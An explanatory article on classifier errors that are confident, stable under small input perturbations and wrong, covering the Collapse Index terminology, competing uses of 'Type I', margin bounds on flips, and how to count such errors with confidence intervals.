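# Type I errors in classifiers: predictions that are confident, stable and wrong

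## What is a Type I error in a classifier, and where does the name come from?

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A testing framework from late 2025 uses the term "Type I error" for a prediction that is wrong, has confidence above a stated threshold, and keeps its label under a stated set of small changes to the input. Suppose a classifier sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and receives a story about a football club selling shares on the stock exchange. An editor would file the story under Business, but the classifier files it under Sports with 97% confidence. The label stays the same, at about the same confidence, when someone misspells a word, paraphrases the headline, reorders the sentences or replaces "shares" with "stock".

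These errors get past the usual safeguards. The football story would get through if an operator sent low-confidence predictions to a person for review, or reran every story with a few typos and held back the ones whose predicted topic changed. Only someone who already knows the right topic can spot the error.

### Confidence, calibration and flips

Most modern classifiers compute one raw score for each class, the logit, and pick the class with the highest. For the football story the logits might be 6.0 for Sports, 2.0 for Business, 1.0 for World and 0.5 for Sci/Tech. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

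p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + ... + exp(z(n))]

Here z(k) is the logit of class k, n is the number of classes, and p(k) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The exponential of 6.0 is about 403 and the four exponentials sum to about 415, so the confidence is 403 divided by 415, or about 0.97. A lead of four points in the raw scores makes Sports about 55 times as probable as Business. This calculation doesn't use the correct label. Training is supposed to make large leads go together with correct answers, but softmax returns 97% for any input whose scores are that far apart, whatever the reason for the gap.

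Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, and calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 predictions it makes at 97% confidence are right. Many classifiers are not well calibrated. Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, warn against reading class probabilities as true confidence levels, because a model can be highly inaccurate even when its confidence is high. Better calibration would reduce the number of confident errors but wouldn't remove them. Out of 1,000 predictions at 97% confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier still gets about 30 wrong, and the confidence figure doesn't help identify them.

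This is why people look for a second signal. A perturbation is a small change to an input that should not change the right answer, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a slight blur in an image. A flip is a change in the predicted class between the original and the perturbed copy. The project page of the Collapse Index, the framework from which the name "Type I error" comes, gives an example from medical text. A model reads "The patient shows no signs of deterioration" and outputs "stable" with confidence 0.94. It reads a paraphrase, in which the patient "exhibits no deterioration symptoms", and outputs "unstable" with confidence 0.91. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the flip shows that one of the answers is wrong, even if nobody checks the patient's condition. The model gives every copy of the football story the same class, so there is no flip to reveal the error.

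### Where the name comes from

Alex Kwon, who publishes as Collapse Index Labs, introduced the term in this sense. The lab's first preprint, *Collapse Index (CI)* (24 November 2025), proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how unstable a model's predictions become under harmless changes. Its public summary covers only instability, not types of error. *The Collapse Index (CI) CrackTest* (7 December 2025) provides a suite of 186 input variants for testing large language models. The numbered types appear in the summary of a third preprint, *Structural Retention Index (SRI)* (22 December 2025), which adds a companion score for how well a model preserves what Kwon calls its decision structure.

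In a forum post about the framework, Kwon also calls Type I errors "stable collapse", though nothing visibly collapses, and describes them as predictions with low instability, high confidence, no flips and a wrong answer. Type II is a shift in the model's confidence between copies of an input while the label stays the same. For example, a model might label a story Business with 95% confidence, then 60% after a paraphrase, then 80%. The third preprint reports 20 such cases among 500 news items. A Type II case need not be an error, since the description doesn't require the answer to be wrong. A test that records only flips would class it as perfectly stable because the label never changes.

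Kwon uses "Type I" inconsistently. Kwon's project page defines it as "confidently wrong", but the same page sorts 500 news items into 479 of Type I, 20 of Type II and 1 of Type III. The classifier's accuracy was 90.8%, which means about 46 errors in 500 items. At least 433 of the 479 must therefore be correct predictions, so "Type I" in that tally can only mean something like "stable", whether right or wrong. In the forum post, Kwon uses the term only for errors, which is the more useful sense and the one in the definition at the start.

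Collapse Index Labs published the preprints itself on Zenodo, an open repository that accepts deposits without peer review, and there is no sign that a journal or conference has reviewed them. The lab also offers evaluations as a service, so it has a commercial interest in the framework. It keeps the formulas for its scores secret. For the structural retention score, it says this is to stop developers from optimizing their models against the metric. It released the dataset for the news experiment and scripts for generating and validating it, so outsiders can check the outputs but not the computation behind them.

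That secrecy matters because of a result in the third preprint. The preprint calls structural retention "orthogonal" to the Collapse Index, which would normally mean that each score carries information the other lacks, but it also reports that the two always add up to exactly 1. If so, each score can be calculated from the other, and neither can reveal instability that the other misses. The structural score therefore can't pick out the 20 Type II cases by itself.

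The copy of the forum post on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, carries an automated rejection notice citing the site's rule against work that a language model generated or heavily co-wrote. Kwon says in the post that a language model did only light editing and compression, and that the framework, experiments and interpretation are original. An automated notice is weak evidence about who wrote what, and the dispute has little bearing on whether the counts are right.

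The definition of a Type I error doesn't depend on the secret formulas. To find one, a tester needs the right label, the predicted label, the confidence, and the predicted labels for a few perturbed copies. Any team with a labelled test set can collect these, using its own confidence threshold and perturbations, and count the wrong predictions that are both confident and stable. It doesn't need to compute a Collapse Index, so the concept can be sound even if the framework around it isn't.

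### Other things with the same name

In statistics, a Type I error is a false positive, which means rejecting a true null hypothesis. A Type II error is a false negative, which means failing to reject a false null hypothesis. People who work with two-class classifiers often borrow these terms. In this sense, a spam filter makes a Type I error when it marks an ordinary email as spam, and a Type II error when it lets spam through.

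This distinction is about the direction of a mistake, not its confidence or stability. If the filter marks a dentist's reminder as spam at 51% confidence and reverses its prediction after one typo, the mistake is a false positive, but Kwon's definition excludes it. Kwon's definition does apply if the filter passes a phishing email as harmless at 99% confidence and keeps passing it through twenty rewordings, though a statistician would call that mistake a false negative. When a classifier sorts news into four topics, no class counts as "positive", so the statistical terms don't apply to the labels in any obvious way.

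There is, however, one way to make them fit, which is to apply them to the decision to trust a prediction instead of to the prediction itself. Let the null hypothesis be "this prediction is wrong and should not be trusted". The test is the pair of checks from the football story: confidence above the threshold, and no flips. A prediction that passes both leads the operator to reject the null hypothesis and act on the answer. If the prediction was wrong after all, the operator has rejected a true null hypothesis, and that is a Type I error in the textbook sense. The textbook Type II error would be a correct prediction that fails one of the checks and goes to a person for no good reason. (Kwon's Type II is something else, so the parallel stops there.)

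On this reading, the statistician's false positive rate corresponds to the fraction of wrong predictions that pass the test, or Type I errors divided by all errors. Suppose a classifier gets 100 items out of 1,000 wrong, and 40 of those 100 predictions pass both checks. The test's false positive rate is then 40%, whereas a scientist testing a drug would commonly tolerate 5%. The scientist can also fix that 5% in advance, because a null hypothesis such as "the drug has no effect" implies how often a given result would arise by chance. The hypothesis "this prediction is wrong" doesn't imply how confident the prediction will be or how often it will flip, so the rate can only be learned by measuring it on items whose right answers are already known.

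Murali and colleagues use the terms in yet another way, following a convention they credit to Nnyaba and colleagues (2024). Their classifier compares a new heartbeat recording with earlier ones and averages the labels of those most like it. It then estimates the probability of each class and puts an interval around the estimate. Under the method's assumptions, the interval contains the true probability at a rate the user chooses, such as 95%. A Type I error is any case in which the predicted class is wrong. A Type II error is a case in which the interval for the predicted class is wide enough to include probabilities below 0.5, which makes the prediction inconclusive.

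The standard version of the classifier was right on 96.2% of 21,892 test heartbeats (84% if undecided cases are counted as errors). The other 3.8% are all Type I errors by this convention, including any hesitant predictions. Many probably were hesitant, because Murali and colleagues found that flagging the most uncertain tenth of predictions caught roughly 40% of the wrong ones. Kwon's definition is meant to exclude such errors, so a "Type I" count from the heartbeat study is not comparable with one from a perturbation test.

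The term "Type I" is most likely to mislead in research on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate alterations of an input that make a classifier go wrong. The familiar attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) named this a Type II attack in *Adversarial Attack Type I* and proposed the reverse. In a Type I attack, the image changes so much that its true class changes, but the classifier gives the same answer. They altered a handwritten 3 until it was an 8, and a digit classifier with 98.64% test accuracy still classified it as a 3.

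Let f1 be the classifier, f2 a reliable judge such as a group of people, x the original input and x′ the altered one. A Type II attack needs f1(x′) ≠ f1(x) while f2(x′) = f2(x), and a Type I attack needs f1(x′) = f1(x) while f2(x′) ≠ f2(x). The numbering comes from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. If "3" is the positive class, an 8 that the classifier accepts as a 3 is a false positive.

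Tang and colleagues call a classifier that is fooled by a Type I attack "over-stable", which sounds very close to Kwon's stable collapse. In both cases the classifier holds on to a wrong answer. But the attack starts with a correct prediction, which a large change to the input makes wrong, while in the football story the prediction was wrong from the start and the changes were too small to alter the right answer. An image from a successful Type I attack might also be a Type I error in Kwon's sense, but checking this would require measuring the classifier's confidence on the new image and then perturbing that image as well.

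The same paper has an argument that applies to both. A classifier that outputs the same class for every input is completely immune to Type II attacks, because no small change can flip its output, but it is useless. Stability under perturbation is therefore not evidence of correctness by itself. It becomes evidence only if a classifier's correct predictions tend to be more stable than its wrong ones, which has to be measured for each classifier.

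### Older names

Researchers were describing confident mistakes long before 2025. The plainest term is "high-confidence errors", which covers every wrong prediction above some confidence threshold, whether or not it is stable under small changes to the input. Type I errors are the stable ones, so a wrong prediction made with 95% confidence doesn't qualify if paraphrasing the input changes it. "Unknown unknowns" is another name for roughly the same group as high-confidence errors. It emphasizes that the operator has no reason to check these predictions, because low confidence would normally be the sign of doubt.

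"Silent failures" has the loosest meaning of the three. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, use it for high-confidence misclassifications. They studied what happens to safety classifiers that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, when a model update shifts those numbers. A shift of about one degree in direction cut the classifiers' ability to separate the two classes from 85% to 50%, on a scale where 50% is chance. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of the misclassifications were made with high confidence. The shift may have caused many of these errors by flipping correct answers, so the 72% can't be used as a count of Type I errors. Kwon uses "silent" for systems that remain accurate and confident on ordinary tests but whose predictions flip under small changes, which is nearly the opposite of a Type I error.

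## When does a prediction count as stable, confident and wrong?

Two testers who agree on the definition of a Type I error can still count different predictions, because each of the three conditions can be set in more than one way. In the forum post *The Collapse Index*, Kwon doesn't give a number for "high" confidence or specify how many copies a tester should make.

### Stable

Take one input and make K perturbed copies of it. The label stability of the prediction is

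S = (1/K) × (number of copies on which the classifier keeps its original label)

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compute S for an image from six altered copies: one rotated by two degrees, one brightened, one with higher contrast, one with faint noise, one blurred and one saved as a compressed JPEG. If only the JPEG copy gets a new label, S is 5/6. Kwon's "no flips" requires S = 1. A tester who accepted 5/6 would count more errors as Type I, but a flip would already have exposed some of them.

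For a Type I error, "stable" refers to changes in the input, with the classifier kept fixed. The term has other meanings in the literature. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, call a classifier stable if its output changes little when the training data change slightly. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, keep the input fixed and look for the smallest change to the classifier's learned probability distribution that changes the prediction.

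Even then, S = 1 is a claim about K particular copies. People often want to know something broader, such as how likely the label is to change in ordinary use. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define stability in this way. They describe the disturbances that an input is likely to meet, such as the measurement noise of a temperature sensor, as a probability distribution, which can differ from input to input. The flip probability is then

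P(flip) = probability that f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

where f is the classifier, x the input and r a random draw from that distribution. To estimate it, they draw many perturbed copies (10,000 per input in their tests on two small datasets) and count the fraction that flip.

If the K copies are independent random draws, S estimates 1 − P(flip), but a handful of copies gives a poor estimate. A prediction that flips under one perturbation in ten has a 53% chance of not flipping in six draws (0.9 to the sixth power). A tester needs about 300 draws without a flip to be 95% confident that the flip probability is below 1%. Kalita and Singh's six copies are not a random sample, since five of the six changes are fixed, so their S measures stability under those particular changes and doesn't estimate a probability.

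A prediction has worst-case stability, the strictest kind, if no perturbation up to some size ε changes the label, even one designed by an attacker to do so. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) measures this by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The prediction is stable in the worst case if that size is greater than ε.

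A prediction can have a tiny flip probability and still fail the worst-case test. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove this for a simple case. Think of an input as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the input. Suppose that the boundary between two predicted classes is flat near this point and lies at distance ε, so a push of size ε straight towards the boundary is enough to reach it. Now draw a random point from the ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is at least ε. The chance that it lands on the other side is at most

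½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. If the random perturbations can be twice as large as the shortest push, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁹². If they can be ten times as large, it is still only about one in ten million. Nearly all directions in such a space run almost parallel to the boundary, so a random step moves very little towards it.

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so Sutton and colleagues also ran the comparison on trained networks. They used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In a typical pair, a small designed perturbation changed the label for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. When the random perturbations could be up to twice as large as the designed one, at least one of the 2,000 caused a misclassification for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6%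 when the limit was five times the designed size, and to 41% when it was ten times.

That last figure is much higher than the formula allows. For a flat boundary at exactly the measured distance, 2,000 draws at ten times the size should succeed for at most one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or the designed perturbations were not the shortest possible. Random testing can therefore find some nearby boundaries, but it needs far larger changes than an attacker does. The gap was wider for larger images, as the formula predicts. In the ImageNet experiment, where each image had about 150,000 numbers, random perturbations at ten times the size affected only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

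Distance to the nearest flip and flip probability can also rank predictions differently. Scher and Trügler describe one input that lies very close to the boundary but only in a narrow range of directions, and another that lies farther away but has the boundary on several sides. The two can have the same flip probability, even though an attacker could flip the first with a much smaller push. In their experiments on a set of flower measurements and a set of radar signals, the two measures gave partly different rankings.

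The usual perturbation test for Type I errors shows only that none of the K copies changed label. With enough random draws, it also supports a claim about the probability of a change, but it can't rule out a perturbation designed to cause one. So the football story could be a Type I error and keep the label Sports under every typo and paraphrase in the test, even if some odd combination of words would change the label to Business.

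### Confident

A prediction usually counts as confident when its largest softmax output meets a threshold. Sahoo and colleagues count a wrong prediction as a silent failure when that output is above 0.8. Kalita and Singh use 0.90 or higher to select confident predictions for separate analysis. Neither threshold has a deeper justification, and the number of Type I errors depends on which one the tester picks. Predictions that meet a threshold can also be unreliable. When Sahoo and colleagues shifted the inputs to their safety classifier, its predictions at 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time.

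A tester can instead set a threshold on the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. The football story has logits of 6.0 for Sports and 2.0 for Business, so its margin is 4.0. With n classes and margin γ, the confidence must lie between

1 / [1 + (n − 1) × exp(−γ)] and 1 / [1 + exp(−γ)]

Confidence is at its lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place, and it approaches its upper limit when all but one of them are far behind. For four news topics, a margin of 4 means a confidence between 95% and 98%. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the same margin allows anything from 5% to 98%, because many small probabilities can add up. A margin threshold from one task therefore doesn't automatically carry over to another.

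Both measures also depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing all four logits of the football story by two lowers the confidence from 97% to 78%, though sports still has the highest score. If the developer applies the same division to every input, no prediction changes and no flip appears or disappears, but the football story falls below both thresholds and no longer counts as a Type I error. Developers rescale logits this way to improve calibration, a method known as temperature scaling. Type I counts from before and after scaling can therefore differ even though the classifier makes the same mistakes.

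Some definitions of stability include the probabilities as well as the label. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a software library that does so. Kalita and Singh measure this with confidence deviation, the average absolute change in the top confidence across the K copies:

D = (1/K) × (sum over the copies of |confidence on the original − confidence on the copy|)

This formula can miss a changed prediction because it compares the highest probability on the original with the highest on the copy, even if they belong to different classes. In Kwon's medical example, the model predicts "stable" at 0.94 and, after a paraphrase, "unstable" at 0.91. D is only 0.03, even though the diagnosis has reversed. One remedy is to compare the probability of the originally predicted class on both inputs. If the model has only these two classes, the probability of "stable" falls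 from 0.94 to 0.09, a change of 0.85.

The defect disappears when S = 1, since the top class is then the same on every copy. Confidence deviation can therefore be safely added to the "no flips" condition, but it can't replace it. Kalita and Singh also combine the two measures into a consistency score, which in its standard form is the average of S and 1 − D, and warn that many different pairs of values can produce the same score. For example, a prediction with no flips and a deviation of 0.20 scores 0.90, as does one that flips on one copy in six with a deviation of about 0.03, but only the first can be a Type I error under the strict rule.

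The definition must also specify whether the confidence threshold applies to the original alone or to every copy as well. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a story Business at 95% confidence and keeps the label on a paraphrase, but at only 60%. With a 90% threshold, this is a Type I error only if the threshold applies to the original alone. That broader definition, which requires high confidence on the original and the same label on every copy, is easier to apply. It also matches what an operator sees when they check confidence once and then look only for changes of label.

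### Wrong

A prediction is wrong if it differs from the true label of the original input. The perturbed copies rarely have their own labels, so the tester assumes that each copy has the same true label as the original. Liu calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant if it doesn't. A typo in "shareholders" is irrelevant to the topic of a news story. Deleting "no" from "shows no signs of deterioration" is relevant, even though it removes only one word.

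Liu distinguishes three losses for scoring the prediction on a perturbed copy of an input. Corrupted-instance loss compares that prediction with the true class of the original. Prediction-change loss compares it with the prediction on the original and doesn't use the true class. Error-region loss compares it with the true class of the copy itself. Each loss is 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ, so the average prediction-change loss over K copies of an input is 1 − S, where S is the fraction of copies that keep the original prediction.

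When a harmless typo is added to the football story, the classifier still labels it Sports and the true class is still Business. The prediction-change loss is 0 and the other two losses are 1, which is the pattern of a Type I error. Suppose a careless paraphrase then drops the share sale and keeps only the remarks about the club's season. An editor would file this copy under Sports, as the classifier does, so the error-region loss is 0. But a tester who reuses the original label, Business, still records a corrupted-instance loss of 1 and wrongly takes the copy as further evidence of a stable error.

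The attack that Tang and colleagues call Type I, in which a 3 becomes an 8 and the classifier still answers 3, is a relevant perturbation with a prediction-change loss of 0 and an error-region loss of 1. (Liu also numbers perturbations from Type I to Type IV. Liu's "Type I" is a small, irrelevant perturbation, so it names the change to the input and not an error.)

Error-region loss would be the best way to score the copies, but Liu points out that the true class of a perturbed input is usually unavailable. Testers therefore have to choose perturbations that they expect not to change the class and, ideally, check a sample. Kalita and Singh used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to classify 360 perturbed images and 60 untouched ones without their labels. It assigned all 420 to their original classes. If the 360 were a random sample and the model's classifications were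 reliable, probably fewer than about 1% of the perturbed images changed class. No person repeated the check, and it excluded the retinal scans, one of the study's four datasets, where a non-expert would be least able to notice a change.

The original label can be wrong too. If an annotator accidentally filed an ordinary match report under Business, a classifier that confidently and stably predicted Sports would be right, but the test would count its prediction as a Type I error.

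### The eight combinations

Once a tester has chosen the threshold and the list of perturbations, every prediction falls into one of eight groups. The last column of the table applies to an operator who acts on a prediction only if it is both stable and confident, and passes all others to a person.

| Stable? | Confident? | Wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Operator accepts a correct answer |
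| Yes | Yes | Yes | **Type I error: operator accepts a wrong answer** |
| Yes | No | No | Low confidence sends a correct answer to a person |
| Yes | No | Yes | Low confidence sends an error to a person |
| No | Yes | No | A flip sends a correct answer to a person |
| No | Yes | Yes | A flip sends a high-confidence error to a person |
| No | No | No | Both checks send a correct answer to a person |
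| No | No | Yes | Both checks send an error to a person |

The operator can't see the "Wrong?" column, so the eight groups look like four.

Stability alone can be useful even when nobody knows the right answer. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer that rejects an applicant based on a classifier's output. If the applicant objects, the insurer would like to show that slightly different input values would have led to the same decision. This would show that the decision didn't depend on a trivial detail, but the rejection could still be a Type I error.

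### Why stable predictions tend to be confident

Some of the eight groups are harder to fill than others, because a large margin makes a prediction both confident and stable. The effect on confidence follows from the limits given earlier. For stability, Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that relates the margin to flips.

Let z(k) be the logit of class k on the original input and z′(k) its logit on a perturbed copy. The change is Δ(k) = z′(k) − z(k). The overall size of the change, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all classes. Let a be the class the classifier predicts on the original, and let γ be the margin. Suppose the prediction flips on the copy, so that some other class b now scores at least as high as a.

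1. On the original, b was at least γ points behind a, because even the second-highest class was γ points behind.
2. To draw level, b must have gained at least γ points on a, which means Δ(b) − Δ(a) ≥ γ.
3. This difference can't exceed the two changes added together without their signs, so γ ≤ |Δ(a)| + |Δ(b)|.
4. For any two numbers u and v, (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²), because the right side minus the left side equals (u − v)², which is never negative. Taking square roots gives |Δ(a)| + |Δ(b)| ≤ √2 × √(Δ(a)² + Δ(b)²).
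5. The squared changes of two classes can't add up to more than the squared changes of all classes, so the last square root is at most ‖Δ‖.

Together these steps give

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

whenever a copy flips. Conversely, if the margin is greater than √2 times the size of the logit change, no flip is possible. Take a prediction with a margin of 5 and a perturbation that moves the logits by 2. The square root of 2 times 2 is about 2.83, which is less than 5, so the label must stay the same. A flip would need a logit change of at least 5/√2, or about 3.54.

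The prediction for the football story has a margin of 4, so it can flip only if the logits move by at least the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Lowering Sports by 2 points and raising Business by 2 is a change of exactly that size, and it is just enough to tie them at 4.0. A larger change doesn't necessarily cause a flip. For example, adding 10 points to each of the four logits is a change of size 20, but it leaves every gap the same.

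The inequality also connects the margin to worst-case stability. Suppose an input change of size s moves the logits by at most L × s, for some fixed number L. Then if the margin is above √2 × L × ε, no input change of size ε or less can flip the label, even one chosen by an attacker. Kalita and Singh credit this form of the result to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018). With L = 10 and a margin of 5, no input change smaller than about 0.35 can flip the label. A perturbation test doesn't require L, because the tester runs the perturbed copies through the classifier and checks whether their labels flip.

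In Kalita and Singh's experiments, the rank correlation between margin and label stability averaged 0.55 (0 means no relation, 1 means identical rankings), so the two overlap considerably but are not the same. One of their classifiers, which they stopped training after 50 steps, was right on 79% of CIFAR-10 images with an average confidence of just 26%. Most of its predictions must therefore fall below either threshold, but it kept its label on 91% of perturbed copies. A prediction with a small margin can still be stable if the perturbations move the logits even less.

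In Kwon's medical example, by contrast, a paraphrase with the same meaning flipped a confident prediction. In a model with two classes, a confidence of 0.94 corresponds to a margin of about 2.75, and a confidence of 0.91 in the opposite answer corresponds to a margin of about 2.31. The paraphrase therefore had a large effect on the scores, moving the gap between the two logits by about 5.06 points, which takes a logit change of at least 3.58.

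The true label doesn't appear in any of the five steps. A wrong prediction with a margin of 5 has the same protection against flips as a correct one with that margin, so anything that gives the wrong class a large lead makes the error both confident and hard to flip. Flips could still help separate wrong predictions from correct ones if perturbations moved the logits further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin, but the inequality doesn't show whether they do.

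## How does a perturbation test count these errors?

A perturbation test sorts predictions into the eight groups described above and counts one of them. The tester needs labelled inputs, a way of altering them, and access to the classifier's labels and confidence. The steps are:

1. Draw labelled inputs that match the classifier's intended use.
2. Choose the perturbations, the number of copies K, the confidence threshold and the number of flips allowed, all before seeing any results.
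3. Check on a sample that each perturbation alters the input and leaves its true class unchanged.
4. Run the classifier on every original and its K copies, which takes K + 1 predictions per input.
5. Sort each prediction by whether it is stable, confident and wrong.
6. Count the predictions that are all three, and divide by a stated total.
7. Put an interval around each rate.
8. Re-examine the labels of the counted cases and correct the count.

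The choices in step 2 all change the count, so a tester who makes them after seeing the results can pick the settings that make the classifier look better. Kalita and Singh chose which values of K to try before they examined their test results. The perturbations should resemble the disturbances that occur in practice, which for a news classifier might include reporters' typos and headlines reworded by another agency. Scher and Trügler warn that these disturbances may change once the system is in use.

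Running the copies takes the most time. With six copies per image, Kalita and Singh measured a slowdown of 8 to 15 times compared with a single prediction. A tester who only wants to count Type I errors can avoid most of this extra time by perturbing only the confident errors, since no other prediction can be a Type I error.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs the news classifier on 1,000 stories and makes 20 random perturbations of each. The confidence threshold is 90%, and a stable prediction is one with no flips. The classifier gets 80 stories wrong, and the invented results are:

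| Prediction | No flip in 20 copies | At least one flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confidence 90% or more | **30** | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, confidence below 90% | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Right, confidence 90% or more | 750 | 90 | 840 |
| Right, confidence below 90% | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 844 | 156 | 1,000 |

The 30 Type I errors can be divided by three different totals:

- Type I rate = 30 / 1,000 = 3.0% of all tested stories
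- Type I share = 30 / 80 = 37.5% of all errors
- Residual error rate = 30 / 780 = 3.8% of the predictions that pass both checks

The Type I rate is the chance that the prediction for a random story is confident, stable and wrong. An operator who acts only on confident, stable predictions would accept 780 predictions, and the residual error rate is the fraction of those that are wrong.

The rate and the share can move in opposite directions. If a new version of the classifier made only 40 errors, 24 of them Type I, the rate would fall to 2.4% while the share rose to 60%. A percentage of "Type I errors" is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, and publishing the whole table avoids the problem.

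### Intervals

Another 1,000 stories from the same source would give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much a fraction could vary from sample to sample. Its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed fraction, n is the denominator, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Type I rate of 3.0% has an interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, and the residual error rate of 3.8% has one of 2.7% to 5.4%. The Type I share is much less certain, at 28% to 48%, because it rests on only 80 errors. A small test can be almost uninformative: 3 Type I errors in 100 stories also give a rate of 3%, but the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

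For the Type I rate, n is 1,000, the number of stories. The classifier made 21,000 predictions in the test, but the predictions for a story and its 20 copies are not independent, so using 21,000 would make the interval far too narrow.

The formula also assumes that the stories are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that classifier test sets can contain duplicates and clusters of related inputs, which makes them less informative than their size suggests. If ten newspapers print the same agency report and the classifier gets it wrong each time, the tester counts one mistake ten times. A tester can remove the duplicates, or treat each group of related stories as a single unit when calculating the interval.

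### What zero flips proves

None of the 30 Type I errors flipped in 20 copies, but their labels might still flip under other perturbations. Suppose a story's label flips with probability q under a random perturbation. The chance that K independent copies all keep the label is (1 − q)^K. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the flip probability:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

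With three copies the bound is 63%, so a test that small rules out very little. The bound falls to 39% with six copies and 14% with 20, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. For large K, the bound is close to 3/K.

These bounds assume independent random draws, so they don't apply to fixed changes such as a two-degree rotation. Twenty paraphrases from one language model may all keep the phrase that misled the classifier, and would then provide less evidence than 20 independent draws.

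Even with independent draws, some predictions pass the test by luck. If the classifier made ten errors, each with a 10% chance of flipping on any copy, about one would probably show no flips in 20 copies and be counted. The tester can't check for this by pooling the 600 unflipped copies of the 30 counted stories, because those stories were counted only because their copies didn't flip. Testing the same 30 stories with new perturbations would be a fair check.

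In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) make a similar point about deliberate attacks. If an attack fails to find a small change that fools the classifier, another search might still find one. They also argue that no finite sample can verify that the share of harmful changes around an input is below a given limit. A sample can only support such a claim at a stated level of confidence.

### A bound from published totals

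Many papers report how often a classifier was wrong and how often its predictions flipped, but not how often an error was stable. These two totals can still put a lower limit on the number of stable errors. Let W be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and F the share with at least one flip. Every wrong prediction either flips on some copy or is stable. The wrong predictions that flip can't be more than F, since F counts every input that flips. Therefore

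share that is wrong and stable ≥ W − F

If a classifier is wrong on 30% of inputs and 12% of inputs show a flip, it must be wrong and stable on at least 18%. The bound works best for classifiers that are inaccurate but stable. In the worked example, 44 errors were stable, but the bound is useless because 8.0% minus 15.6% is negative. The bound also covers stable errors at any confidence, so to bound Type I errors, W has to be the share of inputs with a confident error, and F the share that are confident and flip.

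Some papers give only the average label stability, M. An input that flips at least once has a stability of at most 1 − 1/K, so F can't exceed K × (1 − M). F is also at least as large as the flip rate of the most disruptive perturbation. In Kalita and Singh's tests of four image networks on CIFAR-10, the flip rates of the six perturbations add up to 52%, and the highest is 21.7%, so between 21.7% and 52% of images flipped at least once. The networks were wrong on only about 14% of images, so the bound gives no information there.

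Published robustness scores can be misleading here because many compare the perturbed predictions with the true label. Adversarial accuracy, a common measure that Mu and Lim list, counts an input as a success if the original prediction is right and the attack finds no copy that the classifier gets wrong. In the worked example, a score of this kind based on the 20 random copies would be 80%, since 800 of the 1,000 predictions were correct and never flipped. The 12-point gap between this score and the 92% accuracy comes entirely from correct predictions that flipped. All 80 errors count as failures whether they are stable or not, so the score can't be used to find F.

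### Auditing the perturbations

A prediction can be stable just because the perturbations were weak. Kalita and Singh checked for this by recording how often each of their six perturbations flipped a prediction. The table gives the average flip rates for the four networks on CIFAR-10 and on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 0.0% |
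| Brightness up 10% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Contrast up 10% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Faint noise | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 2.3% |

JPEG compression caused about 40% of the flips on CIFAR-10. A tester who left it out would find many more stable predictions, and probably more Type I errors, without any change in the classifier. On the retinal scans, JPEG caused few flips and noise caused the most, so an audit's results on one dataset don't apply to another. The size of the pixel change is also a poor guide to how many predictions will flip. Brightness changed the CIFAR-10 images about twice as much as JPEG did, but flipped only 2.8% of predictions.

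The rotation did nothing to the retinal scans because they are only 28 pixels wide. A two-degree turn moves each pixel sideways by about 0.035 times its vertical distance from the centre. The outermost row is 13.5 pixels from the centre, so it moves by about 0.47 of a pixel. Kalita and Singh's rotation fills each position with the nearest original pixel, so any shift of less than half a pixel rounds to zero. The rotated scan is therefore identical to the original and gets the same prediction. That left only five working perturbations for a retinal scan, so even a prediction that flipped under all five would have a label stability of 1/6.

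The same thing can happen with text. Changing capital letters has no effect if the classifier converts its input to lower case, and correcting the spelling first would undo many typos. The tester should drop any perturbation that leaves the classifier's input unchanged, and publish the flip rates of the rest. The choice of perturbations also affects comparisons between classifiers. Kalita and Singh ranked their networks by average consistency across six perturbations. When they used one perturbation instead, the agreement with the full ranking averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. With five, it was 0.88.

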